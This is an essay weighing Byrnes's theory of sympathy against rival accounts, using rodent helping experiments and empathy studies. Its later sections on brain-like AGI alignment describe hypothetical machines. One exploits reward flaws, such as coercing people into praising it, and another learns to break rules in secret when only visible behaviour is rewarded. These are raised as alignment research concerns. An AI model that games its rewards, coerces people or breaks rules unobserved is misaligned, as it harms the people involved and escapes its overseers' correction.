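The account of autism is almost untested. Some autistic people describe eye contact as overwhelming, but this supports only one step of the argument. A reader who described herself as autistic told Byrnes that she wanted very much to be liked and had almost no concern for others, the reverse of what he would expect. He suggested that she might have learned to shut out other people's distress because it was too painful, or might not notice her own concern. He also thinks a strong reaction to attention can make one person crave it and another avoid it, depending on whether the reaction becomes overwhelming. Without a way to measure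 the point at which it does, the theory is consistent with either outcome.

A better test would measure arousal directly. Pupils widen and narrow with arousal over about a second, so researchers could compare how people's pupils respond to a direct gaze and to an overheard voice. If Byrnes is right, people who respond much more to the gaze should care more about approval relative to compassion. Finding no such relation could count against his explanation, but finding one wouldn't prove that the circuit exists. Nobody has yet found the neurons that are supposed to represent friend and enemy.

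## Explanations of caring that do without simulation

Byrnes's explanation of compassion has many parts, and most of them are untested. Simpler explanations might be enough. Ben's distress might be unpleasant to Ana in itself, the way a bad smell is. She might be responding to him as a mother responds to a crying baby. Through ordinary learning, she might have come to link other people's expressions to her own feelings, or found that helping friends benefits her. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they lead to different predictions about who helps whom, and experiments on rats and mice can test some of those predictions.

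### Distress that punishes whoever causes it

In 1995, the psychologist James Blair proposed that people have a "violence inhibition mechanism". He took the idea from studies of animal fights. When a losing dog bares its throat, the winner usually stops attacking. Blair suggested that a sad or frightened face has a similar effect on a human aggressor. Metapsychology's review of his book *The Psychopath* describes the mechanism as innate and shared by many mammals. Decety (2011) presents empathy as central to moral behaviour in this model, but the mechanism requires very little empathy, because an inborn circuit could make a frightened face unpleasant without representing anyone's fear.

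Blair's *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual* explains how such a circuit could teach a child right from wrong. When a child hits someone, the victim usually cries, which the hitter finds unpleasant. The amygdala links this unpleasantness to the act, and soon even the idea of hitting feels bad. A parent's smack teaches the lesson less well because it tends to come late, and only when the parent is around. The child mostly learns to fear the parent.

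Words, such as Blair's example "murder", can also become unpleasant by association. So Ben's message could upset Ana because words like "frightened" have often accompanied sights and sounds that she found unpleasant.

Blair's main evidence comes from psychopathy. People with psychopathy have weaker bodily reactions to sad and fearful expressions, and children with psychopathic tendencies are worse at recognizing these expressions. From the age of about three and a half, most children distinguish acts that hurt someone from acts that only break a rule, especially when asked to imagine that no rule forbids either. People with psychopathic traits are less likely to make this distinction. When parents encourage empathy, antisocial behaviour falls in most children, but not in children with these traits.

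A general weakness in learning from unpleasant events would explain this evidence without assuming a special response to distress. People with psychopathy are also slow to learn that a signal predicts a loud noise, and their reaction is weaker and starts later when someone counts down to a painful shock. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did, which also challenges the idea that psychopaths never learn morality.

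A bigger gap is that Blair's mechanism explains why someone stops hurting another person, but Ana did nothing to cause Ben's illness. It also doesn't explain why she would take the train instead of putting her phone away.

### Care for offspring, extended to friends

Mammals have inborn circuits that motivate them to care for their young, which would otherwise die. Care for friends may have evolved when these circuits began to respond to other individuals as well as offspring.

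The review *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* describes the medial preoptic area, a part of the hypothalamus, as the hub of the circuits that control parenting. Female rats with damage there stop fetching and grooming their pups and stop building nests, though they can still move and perceive well enough to do so. Researchers have repeated the finding in mice, marmosets and sheep. In 2018, Johannes Kohl and colleagues traced the connections of one type of cell in this area of the mouse brain. Cells that connected to one region made mice groom pups, while cells that connected to another made them work harder to reach pups, for example by climbing over a barrier. So an inborn circuit can produce a motive to reach another animal, as well as fixed movements on arrival.

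Stephanie Preston, who developed the perception-action model with de Waal, traces human altruism to the care of offspring in her altruistic response model of 2013. She argues that people feel an urge to help when a victim resembles a helpless infant, is obviously distressed and needs help immediately, provided they know what to do. The model fits cases like a stranger who jumps onto railway tracks to pull someone off. The philosopher Patricia Churchland also bases morality on the care of offspring. In her account, mammalian brains came to treat the well-being of offspring somewhat like their own, and in some species this concern spread to mates, relatives and friends. Learning, problem-solving and local custom then turn this concern into moral rules.

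Churchland gives a large role to oxytocin, a hormone that acts in birth and nursing. The evidence that oxytocin drives helping is mixed. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Individual Variability in Rat Helping Behavior* compared rats that free a trapped companion with the roughly 30% that never do. The helpers had more messenger RNA for oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens. But when the researchers suppressed oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus, the rats became less sociable but not significantly less helpful.

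The parental account gives a plausible origin for the motive, but it doesn't explain how Ben's message could trigger it. Ben is a grown man, and a text message doesn't look or sound like an infant. If the old circuit now responds to friends in trouble, it needs a signal that indicates who is a friend and when he is in trouble, which is the symbol grounding problem again. Byrnes could accept the whole evolutionary story and still need his finder and gate.

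### Shared feelings as a product of learning

Heyes, in *Empathy is not in our genes* (2018), accepts that people catch each other's feelings but denies that they inherit a mechanism for it. In her theory, ordinary associative learning links the outward signs of a feeling to the feeling itself. A baby hears itself cry while it is distressed, so the sound of crying comes to trigger distress. The baby can't see its own face, so it needs other people's help to link expressions to feelings. Parents help when they imitate their baby, because a baby that frowns then sees a frown while it has the feeling that goes with it. Later, people who react to the same event together see their own feelings expressed on others' faces, as football fans do when their team misses a penalty.

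Babies get plenty of this experience. Heyes cites studies in which Western infants spent about 65% of their waking hours face to face with a caregiver. During these interactions, the two matched each other's behaviour about once a minute, and 79% of the time the caregiver imitated the baby. Depressed mothers imitate their babies less, and their children tend to be less empathic, although depression also changes family life in many other ways.

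Newborns cry when they hear another newborn cry, which might seem to be evidence against Heyes's theory. She replies that they have already heard themselves cry for hours or days. Her theory then predicts that a baby's own cry should upset it most. One early study found some evidence of this, but Martin and Clark found that babies hardly reacted to their own cries. Heyes points out that those babies had made the cries only 30 seconds earlier, so the sound may have been less novel. That is possible, but the early study is only weak support for her prediction, and Martin and Clark's result counts against it unless her explanation is right.

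A 1982 experiment by Basil Englis and colleagues is better evidence. They repeatedly gave adult volunteers a pleasant experience while the volunteers watched someone else in distress. After only 16 trials, the volunteers' faces and bodily reactions suggested indifference to the other person's feelings, or even envy and sadism. If people inherited a fixed mechanism for matching feelings, we wouldn't expect it to reverse so quickly.

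Heyes also cites a finding that doctors' brains respond less than other people's within 110 milliseconds of seeing someone in pain. She thinks this is too fast for deliberate self-control and suggests that doctors have unlearned the link, since they often see pain while feeling none. Byrnes's theory rules out this kind of unlearning, so he would have to explain the doctors' response another way, perhaps by saying that they attend less to pain.

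Heyes concedes that nobody has tested her theory on the insula or on the part of the cingulate that she thinks is involved, and the evidence that learning creates mirror responses comes mainly from areas that control movement. Her theory also explains only how one person's feelings come to match another's, not why that person helps. She attributes the decision to help to slower processes that take account of the relationship, the person's priorities and how similar situations turned out before. These processes might lead Ana to visit Ben or to avoid him.

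Much of this is compatible with Byrnes's theory, because he also thinks people learn which expressions go with which feelings. He and Heyes disagree about what happens next, because her theory doesn't include an inborn circuit that makes a friend's pain feel bad to us.

### Helping because it pays

Ana might also help Ben without any inborn concern for his feelings. Her parents praised her for sharing toys, friends she helped have helped her in return, and people think well of someone who visits the sick. She could have learned a habit of helping from these rewards.

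In 1971, the biologist Robert Trivers argued that natural selection can favour costly help between unrelated animals if those who receive it tend to return it. Later researchers added the role of reputation, because a person who is generous to one neighbour may get help from another who heard about it. Culture can extend helping further, since communities teach their members whom to help and often punish those who refuse. These arguments explain how helping can last in a population, but an individual still needs a motive to help. Learning could provide one.

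In 2007, Claudia Rutte and Michael Taborsky reported that rats were more likely to pull food within a stranger's reach if other rats had recently done so for them. *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice* reports that comfort from a companion affects how a mouse later grooms others. It also reports that stressed mice that had received such comfort had more activity in a part of the thalamus that processes touch than stressed mice that hadn't. Heyes cites a survey of more than 100,000 people in 63 countries, in which people in collectivist cultures reported more concern for others. But people's answers may mostly reflect how they think they ought to feel.

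Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 18-month-olds will pick up something a stranger has dropped, without praise or a reward. In a later experiment, toddlers who had received a toy for helping were less likely to help once the toys stopped than toddlers who had received nothing. These results make it unlikely that toddlers help only for immediate rewards, but they don't prove that helping is inborn, because parents encourage it from an early age.

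The explanation must also account for why Ana wants gratitude and admiration, since they can reward her only if she does. If she wants them for their own sake, the explanation already includes a social drive similar to Byrnes's Approval Reward. If she wants them only for the favours they bring, it is hard to see why she would nurse a dying friend who can no longer do her any.

### Rats that free a trapped companion

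All four explanations can account for Ana's train journey, so it is useful to test them on animals, which aren't taught good manners. In the best-known experiment, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Helping a cagemate in need*, put a free rat in an arena with a cagemate shut in a narrow restrainer. Within days, the free rat learned to open the door quickly and deliberately. Rats didn't open restrainers that were empty or contained an object. When a second restrainer held chocolate, they opened both and typically shared the chocolate.

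*Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats* (2011) calls rats' freeing of trapped rats strong evidence that helping motivated by empathy has biological roots. According to National Geographic's *Empathic rats spring each other from jail*, all the females and three-quarters of the males opened the door for a trapped rat. De Waal suggested that this kind of helping began with maternal care, which would explain the difference. The difference only weakly supports the parental account, because most males also helped.

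The rats may have had other reasons to open the door. *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior* lists three possible motives: relief from their own tension, the reward of the other animal's company, and a "warm glow" from the act of helping.

#### Does the rescuer just want company?

Alan Silberberg and colleagues argued in 2014 that rats free trapped cagemates because they want company. In their experiments, how readily rats opened the door depended largely on whether this led to contact. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues had found that rats freed a cagemate even when the two couldn't meet afterwards. But a rat that has learned to open a door for company might keep doing so for a while out of habit.

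*Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* offers two better replies to the idea that rats free others only for company. Rats on an anxiety-reducing drug still opened a restrainer to get chocolate but didn't free a trapped cagemate. If they had only wanted company, they should have opened both. In another experiment, rats opened a door to let a soaked rat out of a pool of water but left it shut when the pool was dry, although opening it would have given them just as much company. Silberberg and others later disputed the interpretation of the soaking experiment too.

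In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate* (Blystad, Andersen and Johansen, 2019), rats learned to open the door of a restrainer before any cagemate was inside. They then opened it more often and sooner when it held a cagemate than when it was empty. This rules out simple curiosity about doors as the explanation, but not a wish for company. *Animal empathy reconsidered* (Newen, Griem and colleagues, 2026) still describes the rats' behaviour as highly debated.

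Wanting company probably isn't the whole explanation, but the evidence against it fits Blair's kind of explanation very well. A trapped or soaked rat may squeak or give off an odour that other rats find unpleasant, and opening the door stops the signal at its source. An anxiety-reducing drug would make the signal less unpleasant and so weaken the motive to open the door. Researchers had a similar problem in the 1960s. *Why help others?* describes rats that pressed a bar that helped another rat hanging in a harness. In 1963, J. J. Lavery and P. J. Foley showed that rats would also press a bar to turn off white noise, so pressing it for the hanging rat may not have been altruistic.

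Byrnes himself says his circuit isn't needed to explain why the rats free their companions. Rats might squeak in a certain way when they are happy, and other rats might find that squeak rewarding. A rat could then learn to free its companion to hear that squeak.

Ants also rescue trapped nestmates. According to *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, the rats at first dug at the restrainer and bit it in a way strikingly similar to the ants' behaviour. Ants probably respond to a chemical signal, so an animal can attempt a rescue without anything like Byrnes's finder. The rats went further and learned to use a door that rats never meet in nature, which suggests that they wanted the result and weren't just performing an inborn rescue movement, though the result they wanted could have been an end to the squeaking.

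### Strains, food and unconscious companions

Rats don't help every distressed rat, which is a problem for the simplest version of the cue explanation. In Ben-Ami Bartal's 2014 experiments, rats freed strangers of their own strain but usually not strangers of an unfamiliar strain. After living with a single rat of the other strain for two weeks, they also freed strangers of that strain. Rats raised from birth among another strain helped strangers of that strain but not strangers of their own strain.

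This rules out two explanations: an inborn preference for rats that look or smell like relatives, and a squeak that is equally unpleasant whichever rat makes it. Blair's explanation can still work if familiarity controls how strongly a rat reacts to the squeak, but then it needs something like Byrnes's setting for friend and enemy. An explanation based on parental circuits would need a similar addition.

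Heyes predicts that rats should react more to familiar companions, because the animals have been startled by the same things at the same time. The adopted rats, which did not help strangers of their own strain, fit her theory less well. A rat hears its own squeaks and smells its own fear however it grows up, so it should have learned to respond to its own strain. She could reply that these rats caught the strangers' distress but had no motive to relieve it.

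Rats also help when nobody is in danger. Cristina Márquez and colleagues (2015) put pairs of rats in a double maze, where one rat chose between an arm that gave food only to the chooser and an arm that fed both rats. The chooser got the same amount either way, yet most choosers came to prefer the arm that fed both, as long as the partner showed that it wanted the food on that side. *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* reports that rats also adjust how they share food to how much the partner needs it.

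An alarm signal that stops aggression can't easily explain this generosity, since no rat was attacking or trapped. A happy squeak that the chooser finds rewarding could explain it, and so could Heyes's theory, if rats catch each other's pleasure and learn to produce it. Reciprocity is a weaker explanation here because the chooser gained no extra food by being generous, though rats that had benefited from sharing elsewhere might have formed a habit.

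In 2025, several laboratories reported that mice tend unconscious companions. In one of these studies, by Wenjian Sun and colleagues, mice sniffed and groomed an anaesthetised cagemate, then often bit at its mouth and pulled out its tongue. This opened the airway, and the cagemate recovered sooner. The mice did this more for familiar animals than for strangers.

An inborn reaction to a limp, unresponsive body seems a more likely explanation of the behaviour. Neither the usual signals of distress nor shared feelings can explain it, because an unconscious mouse doesn't squeak or look frightened and presumably has no feelings to share. Parental care is a plausible source of the reaction, since mothers lick newborn pups vigorously and this helps them start breathing. The mice might also simply have been trying to get their companion to respond, so the wish for company could explain the behaviour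 too. Repayment could play a part only if the mice had somehow learned this treatment, and laboratory mice have few chances to do so.

A newer experiment does connect helping with a shared state. *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that mice came to match the stress of a cagemate in pain, and that they groomed the cagemate and licked its injury. Neurons in the hypothalamus released the hormone vasopressin into the amygdala, and cells there sent signals to an area involved in reward. The researchers traced both the shared stress and the care to the same cells in the amygdala.

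This is the best rodent evidence that catching a companion's distress can lead to care through an inborn circuit. It counts against the idea that all helping is done for company or repayment. But the mouse might catch the stress from an odour or a squeak, as Heyes or Blair would expect. The commentary *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving* adds that levels of a stress hormone fell in both animals, so the mouse may also have been relieving its own discomfort.

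### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations differ most clearly in cases that the usual experiments leave out. The table compares their predictions, along with those of Byrnes's theory.

| Explanation | A person whom nobody imitated in childhood | A stranger who suffers silently | An adult animal without young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress is unpleasant in itself (Blair) | Reacts normally to crying and frightened faces | Reacts only if a word or scene has become a learned sign of distress | Reacts like any other adult |
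| Care for offspring, extended | Reacts normally, apart from any effects of neglect | Weak reaction unless the stranger seems young or helpless | Can help, but perhaps less readily than a parent |
| Learned matching (Heyes) | Catches feelings from voices, but less from faces | Catches the feeling if the situation has learned links to it | Depends on experiences shared with companions |
| Helping pays | Helps if helping has brought rewards | Helps if custom requires it or others will find out | Helps if it has gained from helping |
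| Reading through one's own feelings (Byrnes) | Reacts normally after learning in some other way what expressions mean | Reacts on learning of the suffering, if the stranger counts as a friend | Reacts like any other adult |

People with Moebius syndrome, whose faces are paralysed from birth, come fairly close to the first case. Their parents can't imitate smiles that the children never make. In 2010, Kathleen Bogart and David Matsumoto tested 37 people with the syndrome and found that they recognized facial expressions about as well as other people did. This suggests that people can learn what expressions mean without imitation, but Heyes's prediction is about catching other people's feelings, which the test didn't measure.

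Animals without young provide a weaker test of the parental account than they seem to, because both sexes have the parental circuits before they have offspring. Male mice that have never mated usually attack pups, but when researchers switched on certain cells in the preoptic area, these males groomed the pups instead. A better test would be whether female rats free more trapped adults after raising a litter than before. The parental account makes an increase more likely, while the other accounts give no particular reason to expect one.

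Silent suffering is the hardest case for Blair and the closest to Ana's. He can say that Ben's words have become unpleasant through past associations. But suppose Ana has had a certain kind of headache, always alone in a dark room, and has never seen or heard anyone else have one. A stranger then calmly mentions that he has the same headache. If Ana feels sorry for him, a learned distress signal is a poor explanation, because she has never encountered that headache together with signs of another person's distress. Heyes could explain why the words remind Ana of her own pain, and Byrnes adds a reason why she would want the stranger's pain to stop.

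## Whether the drive aims at people or at the signs of people

If Ana is pleased whenever Ben smiles, she may want Ben to be happy, or she may only want to see smiles. We usually can't tell which by watching her, because happy people smile more than unhappy ones. We can tell only when Ben's smile is false or Ana can't see his face.

Suppose Ana's reward follows the simplified formula F × A × P, with F = 0.8 for a friend and A = 0.5. P is 0.6 for someone happy and –0.6 for someone unhappy. A sign-based reward gets P from an inborn smile detector, while a belief-based reward gets it from how Ana thinks the person feels. The table's last column shows the reward she would get if P followed the person's actual feelings, which no brain circuit can track directly.

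| Situation | Sign-based reward | Belief-based reward | Reward that followed the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A happy friend smiles at Ana | +0.24 | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| An unhappy friend forces a smile, and Ana knows it | +0.24 | –0.24 | –0.24 |
| A computer-made face smiles, and Ana knows what it is | +0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| A friend suffers far away, and Ana knows it | 0 | –0.24 | –0.24 |
| An unhappy friend's smile fools Ana | +0.24 | +0.24 | –0.24 |

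The sign-based reward is right only when a happy friend is in view. If this were her only motive, Ana would be content to make Ben smile while he is still afraid, or to cover her walls with photographs of smiling strangers, and she would have no reason to take the train. The belief-based reward is right in the first four cases, but only because Ana's beliefs are true in all of them. When she mistakes a smile for happiness, it is as wrong as the sign-based one.

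In Byrnes's proposed circuit, the drive aims partly at people and partly at their signs. The finder that reads feelings learns from Ana's own pleasure, and she is often pleased without seeing a smile, so her concept of pleasure should gain far more weight than her concept of a smile. Once she knows that Ben is forcing his smile, the finder should read his feeling as unpleasant. But the social attention reflex learns from detectors for faces, voices and touch, so signs have more influence over whether she responds to something as a person at all.

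People's reactions to computer-made faces look like such a mixture. In 2006, Mel Slater and colleagues repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with 34 volunteers, who gave electric shocks to a virtual woman when she answered questions wrongly. They all knew that neither she nor the shocks were real. Those who could see and hear her still tended to react as if they were hurting someone, and their bodies showed signs of stress. Unlike in the table, a true belief evidently doesn't reduce the reaction to zero.

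### Could a belief-based drive lead to self-deception?

If Ana's reward depends on what she believes, the easiest way to raise it seems to be to change the belief. A pill that convinced her Ben was well would raise her reward from –0.24 to +0.24, and she wouldn't have to take the train.

Byrnes (2023), in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, doesn't expect a machine that wants people to flourish to make itself falsely believe that they are flourishing. If a supervillain threatened to blow up the moon, he says, he wouldn't protect his love of the moon by convincing himself that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to his ceiling, because he would judge that plan by what he values now. Similarly, when Ana considers the pill, she weighs how she would feel afterwards, but she also pictures Ben ill and alone while she cheerfully forgets him, and that thought is unpleasant.

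The argument assumes that Ana has come to want Ben to be well. But when she comforts Ben and feels relieved, the thought "Ben is better" is active just before that reward, and "I can stop worrying" probably is too. She may learn to want both outcomes, and the pill would satisfy her wish to stop worrying.

A second obstacle to self-deception is that people can't choose their beliefs, because the cortex forms them by predicting sensory input. But Ana can leave Ben's next message unopened, or ask him only questions she expects him to answer cheerfully. She could then reach a comforting conclusion even if her cortex learned correctly, because the evidence it learned from would be biased.

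She can also think about something else. The moon argument doesn't prevent this, because her attention can drift without a plan, so she never has to consider whether she would approve of abandoning Ben. When her thoughts move from him to a television programme, her reward rises from –0.24 to 0, and learning from reward makes the same drift more likely next time.

### Why people don't always look away

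Byrnes finds it unsurprising that people ignore suffering, but puzzling that anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. In *Social drives 1*, he suggests several reasons why they do. Approval Reward makes people like to imagine themselves as compassionate, because others would admire them for it. Anxiety also pulls attention back to a problem against a person's will. People have other social drives too, including love and a drive to think about and spend time with other people.

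These reasons are plausible, but none of them is sympathy. If Byrnes is right, the reward that makes Ben's suffering unpleasant to Ana can't by itself keep her thinking about him.

Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues (2019), in *Empathy Is Hard Work*, studied how often people choose to share a stranger's feelings. Volunteers repeatedly chose between two decks of cards, and after each choice they saw a photograph of a person. If they chose one deck, they were told to feel what the person was feeling and describe it. If they chose the other, they were told to describe something more detached, such as the person's age and gender. A timer set the same minimum time for both tasks, and nobody had to help or give money. Across 11 studies with 1,204 people, volunteers chose the empathy deck only about 36% of the time, and they became less willing to choose it as the task went on.

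Volunteers avoided sharing the feelings of happy people just as much, so they weren't simply avoiding other people's distress. In one study they chose the empathy deck 34% of the time for happy faces and 35% for angry ones. They also preferred rating their own reaction to a picture over rating someone else's, so they weren't avoiding feelings in general. They described empathy as harder work, and the less successful they felt at it, the less they chose it. In two studies, researchers told some volunteers that they were better at empathy than 95% of others, and the avoidance disappeared. Those volunteers chose empathy 48% and 51% of the time, compared with 22% and 33% for volunteers told they were only average.

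The happy faces are a problem for Byrnes's theory only if strangers count as friends. If F is close to zero for a stranger in a photograph, the stranger's happiness brings little reward, and the effort of empathizing can easily outweigh it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about Ana and Ben. *Empathy at the Gates* (2022), a review, reports that people are more willing to accept the burdens of empathy for relatives and avoid empathy when helping would demand too much of them.

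Later experiments complicate the explanation based on effort. Moche, Noryd and colleagues (2025), in *To empathize with a group or an individual?*, repeated the task with 296 people. Participants again avoided empathy when the pictures showed one person, choosing it 34% of the time, but they chose it 53% of the time when the pictures showed a group. Describing a group felt almost as hard as sharing its feelings, which fits the effort explanation, but the groups also showed a wider range of expressions.

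*Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (2026) found no significant link between how hard people rated empathy and how often they chose it, though its estimates were imprecise. In *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* (2026), twenty people with amygdala damage did not rate the empathy deck as more unpleasant than the other deck, while patients with damage elsewhere did. Byrnes puts some of his social predictors in the amygdala, but he also names other possible sites, so the preserved motivation in these patients doesn't clearly contradict him.

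A result in *Absence and Presence of Human Interaction* (2020) supports his suggestion that other social drives keep people's attention on each other. Lonely volunteers chose empathy more often than other volunteers did. They found it just as much work, but felt more social support from the people in the pictures. That support gives them a reason to attend to people, but the reason doesn't depend on how those people are doing.

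### The experience machine

Philosophers have long asked whether people care about more than appearances. In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, convinced that it was all real. He expected most people to refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and not just experience doing them. Any friends they had in the machine would also only seem happy, since those friends would not be real people.

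Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse to enter an experience machine, which would simulate a pleasant life for them, because they prefer the life they already have. In a 2010 study, he asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. When he told them their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay. Half chose to stay when they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 46% did when he told them nothing about their real life. People who valued reality above everything else would have left in all three cases.

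Results from other studies are mixed too. Dan Weijers reported in 2014 that 84% of students rejected a machine much like Nozick's, but many gave reasons that the scenario rules out, such as fear that the machine would fail. When he asked what was best for a stranger who had already spent half his life in one, answers were almost evenly split. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that 29% would accept the machine, 53% would take a pill that gave similarly pleasant experiences, and 89% would take a pill that improved their abilities.

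Contact with reality therefore seems to matter to many people, but other things can outweigh it. The studies are also a poor test of concern for others, because the machine replaces a person's whole life. Someone who stays may feel loyal to the family they know there. And someone who refuses may be acting on a belief-based reward, because from outside the machine they know the smiling friends inside it aren't people.

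Whether we would put a friend in the machine may be a more revealing question. Byrnes points out that Sympathy Reward gives us some motive to do so against the friend's wishes, or to slip a perfect antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink. He thinks Approval Reward opposes this motive and usually outweighs it. If so, even a reward based entirely on true beliefs can miss part of what we mean by caring about Ben. That reward depends on how he feels, but he may also want to know the truth about his scan or finish a difficult book.

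Ana can also misjudge what would make Ben happy. Byrnes notes that people often want others to be in situations that they themselves would enjoy. If Ana loves company when she is ill and Ben prefers to be alone, her visit may comfort her more than him.

### Errors about who counts

In Byrnes's account, Ana's sympathy for a suffering man can fail at several points in the circuit. She may not think about him at all. She may think about him without the social attention reflex firing, for example because she is looking at his deformities instead of his face, or sees him as a kind of machine. She may see him as an enemy, which makes F negative, or as unimportant, which makes A small. Or she may believe that he is fine, which makes P positive.

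Dehumanisation, the failure to see people as people, can involve several of these errors. Each error reduces Ana's discomfort, and Byrnes thinks people are often motivated to make them. Someone who profits from another person's misery may therefore come to see that person as less than human, or as happier than they are.

Brain scans suggest that seeing someone as a person can depend on what we are thinking about. In 2006, Lasana Harris and Susan Fiske showed students photographs of people from different social groups. Part of the medial prefrontal cortex that is usually active when people think about others responded less to photographs of homeless people and drug addicts. In later work, the response returned when students had to judge something as trivial as whether the person in the picture would like a particular vegetable. However, activity in this region doesn't measure concern.

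People also make the opposite error and feel concern for things that have no feelings. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box. All but one described the shapes largely as living beings that chased, fought or hid from each other. The shapes had no faces or voices, so movement alone can be enough to make people see something as alive. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) lists the way people walk, faces, speech sounds and soft touch as likely inborn signs of a person.

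Dolls and cartoon characters have many of these signs, and people can feel sorry for them while knowing they aren't real. Byrnes speculates that images once had a much stronger effect. Mesopotamians fed and dressed the statues of their gods and took them to visit other statues, and he suggests that realistic images seemed alive to adults in the region until some time between 1300 and 800 BC. But Mesopotamians may have treated the statues this way because they believed gods lived in them, rather than because they were reacting to the statues' faces.

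We can call these reactions errors only if we already know who has feelings. Byrnes thinks Blake Lemoine made such an error when he tried to help LaMDA, a Google chatbot that Lemoine believed was sentient. Byrnes takes no position on insects. He notes that some people see bees as automatons until they read an essay about bees or people they admire start to care about them. These people can't use the drive to determine which of their two views is right.

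### When the signs or the concepts change

Byrnes argues that when a drive learns about people from inborn signs, it is dangerous both for the learning to continue and for it to stop at some point, a problem he calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Inborn circuits supply labels, such as "a person is here", which train a person's gut reactions. If this training continues, new technology can produce things that trigger the label without serving its purpose. If it stops, the person's concepts keep changing, and the old reactions may no longer correspond to anything in particular.

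The delta rule shows how continued training can go wrong. Suppose a predictor learns from an inborn face detector, and its context has two features, "looks like a person" and "has feelings". In a world without screens, these always occur together, so each gets a weight of 0.5. Then Ana starts using an app with a lifelike face. She knows it has no feelings, but her detector still fires. If she alternates between the app and real people, and the learning rate is 0.1, the weights change like this:

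| Encounters with the app, each followed by a real person | Weight of "looks like a person" | Weight of "has feelings" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.07 |

The predictor learns only to predict the face detector, and it gets better at this. After fifty rounds it responds almost fully to the app and hardly at all to a creature that has feelings but doesn't look human. Pausing the learning when nobody is present wouldn't prevent this, because the detector responds to the app as it would to a person. Real predictors have many more features, so the drift might be much slower or might not happen. But the example shows that Ana's gut reactions can stop distinguishing the app from a person even though she knows the difference.

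If learning had stopped before the app arrived, the weights would have stayed at 0.5. But "has feelings" is a learned concept too. If Ana studies neuroscience or philosophy and starts thinking about minds in a completely new way, her new concepts may have no connection to the old reaction. She could be indifferent to things she would once have cared about, or react strongly to an outdated idea.

#### Sculpting desires too much or too little

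*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) makes a similar argument about desires in general. A brain-like AGI would have one learning process that improves its picture of the world and another that "sculpts" its desires to fit its reward function. Too much sculpting produces a machine that exploits flaws in the rewards. For example, if human praise is rewarding, it might kidnap people's families to force them to praise it. Stopping the sculpting leaves desires that depend on what the machine happened to learn first, much as a gosling's attachment depends on whether it first saw its mother or a boot. Those desires also rest on concepts whose meaning may change.

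To illustrate the problem, Byrnes imagines a being called Omega who offers him a series of bargains. On the first day, he presses a button that saves 100,000 people from HIV but puts a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away for any signal from it ever to reach him. The bargains get worse, until the button would destroy a planet of happy aliens in return for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He refuses that bargain, even though nobody would ever find out.

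A machine rewarded only for its visible behaviour might respond differently to a series of temptations like this. If it breaks small rules without getting caught and benefits each time, it learns that breaking rules in secret is good. Byrnes explained the difference by saying that the thought of the aliens' suffering is immediately unpleasant to him, even though he can't see them. He also stressed that people learn what to feel about others mainly when others are present, and don't unlearn it when alone.

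In 2026 he withdrew the conclusion he had drawn from this, that pausing such learning makes an agent less ruthless. By itself, he says, pausing it produces things like phobias, in which an old fear persists because nothing corrects it. The aliens are protected because the reward depends on the right thing, the belief that they are happy.

The correction seems right, and it makes the difference between signs and beliefs more important than the timing of learning. Timing still matters in Byrnes's theory, because a finder that kept learning while Ana thought about other people would gradually stop responding to their pain. Pausing the finder's learning can preserve a reward that already depends on her beliefs, but it can't make a reward based on signs depend on beliefs instead.

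A commenter on the 2025 essay objected that we don't need imaginary aliens to test human compassion. For most of history, they argued, people tolerated slavery while seeing slaves suffer every day, and most people still eat meat. On this view, much of our concern for distant strangers comes from culture and explicit reasoning, which can gradually change how we feel. The claim that almost nobody minded slavery before the eighteenth century overlooks the slaves, but the general point is fair, since a drive that could make someone care about invisible aliens has often failed to make people care about those who serve them.

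Byrnes finds both sides of his dilemma unacceptable at first sight, but he doubts that anyone can avoid it, since people face it too. If he has to choose, he mostly prefers to let learning continue, as it does in humans. People who meet a strange new case can keep imagining it from different angles and noticing how they feel, though this helps only while their feelings still respond to the right things.

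### Choices that hold when signs and facts diverge

Byrnes raises a related problem in his 2023 plan. A pattern of brain activity that seems to stand for "human flourishing" might instead stand for someone saying those words. Similarly, a pattern that seems to stand for "Ben is happy" might stand for "Ben looks happy". Ordinary experience won't reveal which meaning the pattern has, because Ben usually looks happy when he is. How someone seems may even be easier to learn than how they are, because it predicts more directly what they will do next.

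Ana's drive therefore aims at Ben if her choices still serve him when following the signs would not. If he smiles but she suspects he is frightened, she asks him about it, even though the answer may make her feel worse. If she learns that a sad face on her screen belongs to a program that feels nothing, she stops giving it time that Ben needs.

The most demanding choice would be between two outcomes. In one, Ben recovers but Ana gets a false report that he has died. In the other, he dies but she still believes he is well. If she cares about Ben, she should choose his recovery and accept the grief. A belief-based reward can lead her to this choice because she knows, when she makes it, what will happen to him in each case, but a sign-based reward can't unless she has some other motive.

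Real choices of this kind exist, though they are less clear-cut. Parents buy life insurance knowing they won't be alive to see it help their children, and people give anonymously to strangers they will never hear from. Approval Reward may still contribute, since a donor can imagine others admiring the gift. A person may also pass one such test and fail another, as when a parent who pays for life insurance changes the channel during a famine appeal.

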